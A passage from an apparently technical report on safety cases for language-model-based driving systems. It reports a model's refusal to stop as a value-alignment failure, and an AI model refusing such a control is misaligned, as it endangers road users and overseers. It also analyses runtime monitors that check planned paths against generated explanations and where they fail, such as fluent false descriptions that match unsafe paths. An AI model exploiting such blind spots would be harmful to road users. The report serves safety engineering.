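Lane information helped because a car following a bend moves sideways in plain coordinates, which can look like a lane change. Even a small judge model given lane information did better than the strongest one without it.

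A mismatch between a path and its explanation was a useful warning sign. Of the 26 mismatched paths, 27% were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching paths. The best monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. The other two unsafe paths matched their explanations, so even a monitor that caught every mismatch would have missed them.

Fog could make that last kind of failure more common. If Alpamayo misses a pedestrian, writes that the lane is clear and plans to keep going, the text and the path agree, so the monitor raises no alarm. The tests also exclude the 50 unreliable explanations, which came with eight more unsafe paths. Yu and colleagues removed these explanations using human labels and say that a real system would have to screen out such explanations while driving.

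Speed is also a problem. The car makes a new plan every tenth of a second, but one of the better judges took 3.75 seconds per check, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 52 metres. The fastest judge took about 0.1 seconds but had the lowest score of the four, 0.65. For another judge, requiring two alarms in a row reduced false alarms but also lowered the share of mismatches it found from 88% to 60%.

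### Signals that bypass the text

The text-only limit applies only while text is the component's sole input. The most direct remedy is to send sensor health separately, for instance as a visibility reading straight from the fog monitor to the planner. Suppose this reading makes the car slow down in 90% of the fog scenes where the description omits the pedestrian without expressing doubt. The remaining 3% then falls to 0.3%, which is within the limit. If the fog monitor uses the same camera and fails in half of those scenes, 1.5% remains.

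A separate reading also resolves an ambiguity in the sentence "The road ahead is clear", which can mean that the model saw nobody in the 80 metres of road it checked, or nobody in the 20 metres it could make out. A fixed field for the checked distance would distinguish the two, provided that the value is measured and not estimated by the writer model. The planner would need training on the new format, since LMDrive handled unfamiliar formats badly.

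The safety case also needs a check with access to raw data, preferably from a different type of sensor, such as radar. In *Drive the Thoughts*, people did this check by comparing the explanations with the video.

More components that read the same text do not provide this protection. If the manufacturer adds a second planner and a monitor, all three receive the same misleading description in the same 3% of fog scenes, so their failures are far from independent. Two writer models would help somewhat, but they could still fail together if they used the same camera or had learned the same stock phrases.

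The table compares these requirements with those for a component that reads raw sensor data. The component that reads generated text needs the evidence in both columns, because its text is generated from an image.

| Subject | Raw sensor data | Additional evidence for generated text | Basis for the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input errors | Miss rate at each severity of fog, dirt or noise | Omissions and inventions at each severity | Inferred from the errors Yu and colleagues found on undegraded images |
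| Response to bad input | Braking after missed or late detections | Braking after false, reworded, garbled or empty text | Rewording tested by Li and colleagues, garbled text by Teymoorianfard and colleagues; the response to false text in fog is inferred |
| Sensor health | A monitor that checks the image | A signal that reaches the planner without passing through the text | Inferred from the text-only limit |
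| Independent check | Comparison with another sensor | Comparison of the text with raw data, and of the action with the text | Yu and colleagues call for screening of the text and test the second comparison |
| Common causes | Shared sensors, processors or training data | Shared text or writer model | Inferred from the text-only limit |
| End-to-end test | From foggy scene to braking | The same test with the real writer model in the chain | Feakins and colleagues test a similar chain from speech to action |
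| Updates | Retest after retraining the network | Retest the planner after any change to the writer model or text format | Inferred from the scores of Li and colleagues |

### Gaps in ISO/PAS 8800 and RAISE

Feakins and colleagues tried to build a safety argument for language models in vehicle control and could not complete it. One obstacle was delay, which they place under ISO 21448. The slowest model they tested took 17.5 seconds on average to choose an action, and up to 103 seconds. The other was value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines as behaviour in line with human values and the system's intended purpose. They give the refusal to stop as an example of a value alignment failure, and they found that the standard covers value alignment in only a few short sections.

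One measure they identify in ISO/PAS 8800 is "value specification", which for a language model means telling it in plain text how to behave. They consider this untested in safety-critical systems and found it unclear how a runtime monitor for such a model would work. The standard's suggestions include robustness testing, which could cover descriptions of foggy images, but engineers would first have to decide that accurate descriptions are part of the task.

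*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents RAISE, a method for building safety cases for VLAs. RAISE provides two argument templates, one for rejecting dangerous instructions from the user and one for accepting safe ones. It also extends the usual hazard analysis with "safe events", which record what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. The paper uses SimLingo, a camera-only VLA, as its example, in nine simulated situations such as overtaking, reversing and crossing an intersection.

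Both templates are useful for text that people give to the car. A car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first template but not the second. Neither template covers the text that the model generates. In fog, the rest of the SimLingo argument depends on the goal that the system processes camera information properly. An instruction to overtake may be safe at 200 metres' visibility but dangerous at 50, so a VLA that fails to recognise the fog may accept an instruction it should reject. RAISE leaves perception inconsistencies, uncertainty and ambiguous or adversarial language to future work. A template for generated text would need goals for at least the omission rate, the response to false text and the separate health signal.

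### The case for text interfaces

One reason to put text between the camera and the brakes is that people can read it. The annotators in *Drive the Thoughts* could identify a false claim about the vehicle ahead by comparing one sentence with the video. Nobody can do that with the thousands of internal values that neural networks usually pass to each other. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's method of working back from a collision requires signals that a person can interpret, so a text interface could make part of that analysis possible again. Engineers can also write a false sentence and observe how the car responds.

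Readable text can still be false, and an engineer may accept a fluent false sentence as easily as a planner does. An object list is also readable, and a program can check it more easily than text. Text has the greatest advantage over a fixed list when it describes things the list has no field for, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

There is some evidence that text improves driving. The best version of the text raised LMDrive's score by 31%, and Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which written messages about traffic lights raised it by 14%, although the lights were already visible in the images. Both results came from adding text to the images, so neither supports replacing the images with text. The 31% gain also relied on perfectly accurate facts, which a camera cannot supply in fog.

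Text also lets people write constraints in ordinary language, such as "do not overtake when visibility is below 100 metres". The linking words in Li's experiment are a modest test of this, because they tie the planned manoeuvre to a condition, as in "turn left, but yield to the pedestrian". They accounted for about 4 of the 10 points gained (95% interval 7% to 71% of the gain). On a second version of LMDrive, their effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even on the first version, the linked text did worse than the unlinked facts on seven of the 16 routes and better on five. LMDrive can evidently respond to a written condition, but not reliably enough for a safety case to assume it will.

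The manufacturer should therefore also enforce any important constraint with a program outside the model, and test the two together. Li and colleagues added such a program to the second version of LMDrive, with a check for wrong turns and fixed limits on steering and throttle. The wrong-turn check never triggered, but the driving score fell from 40.5 to 35.7. They attribute the drop to the steering limit, which cut short the sharper evasive turns the model made in response to the more detailed text.
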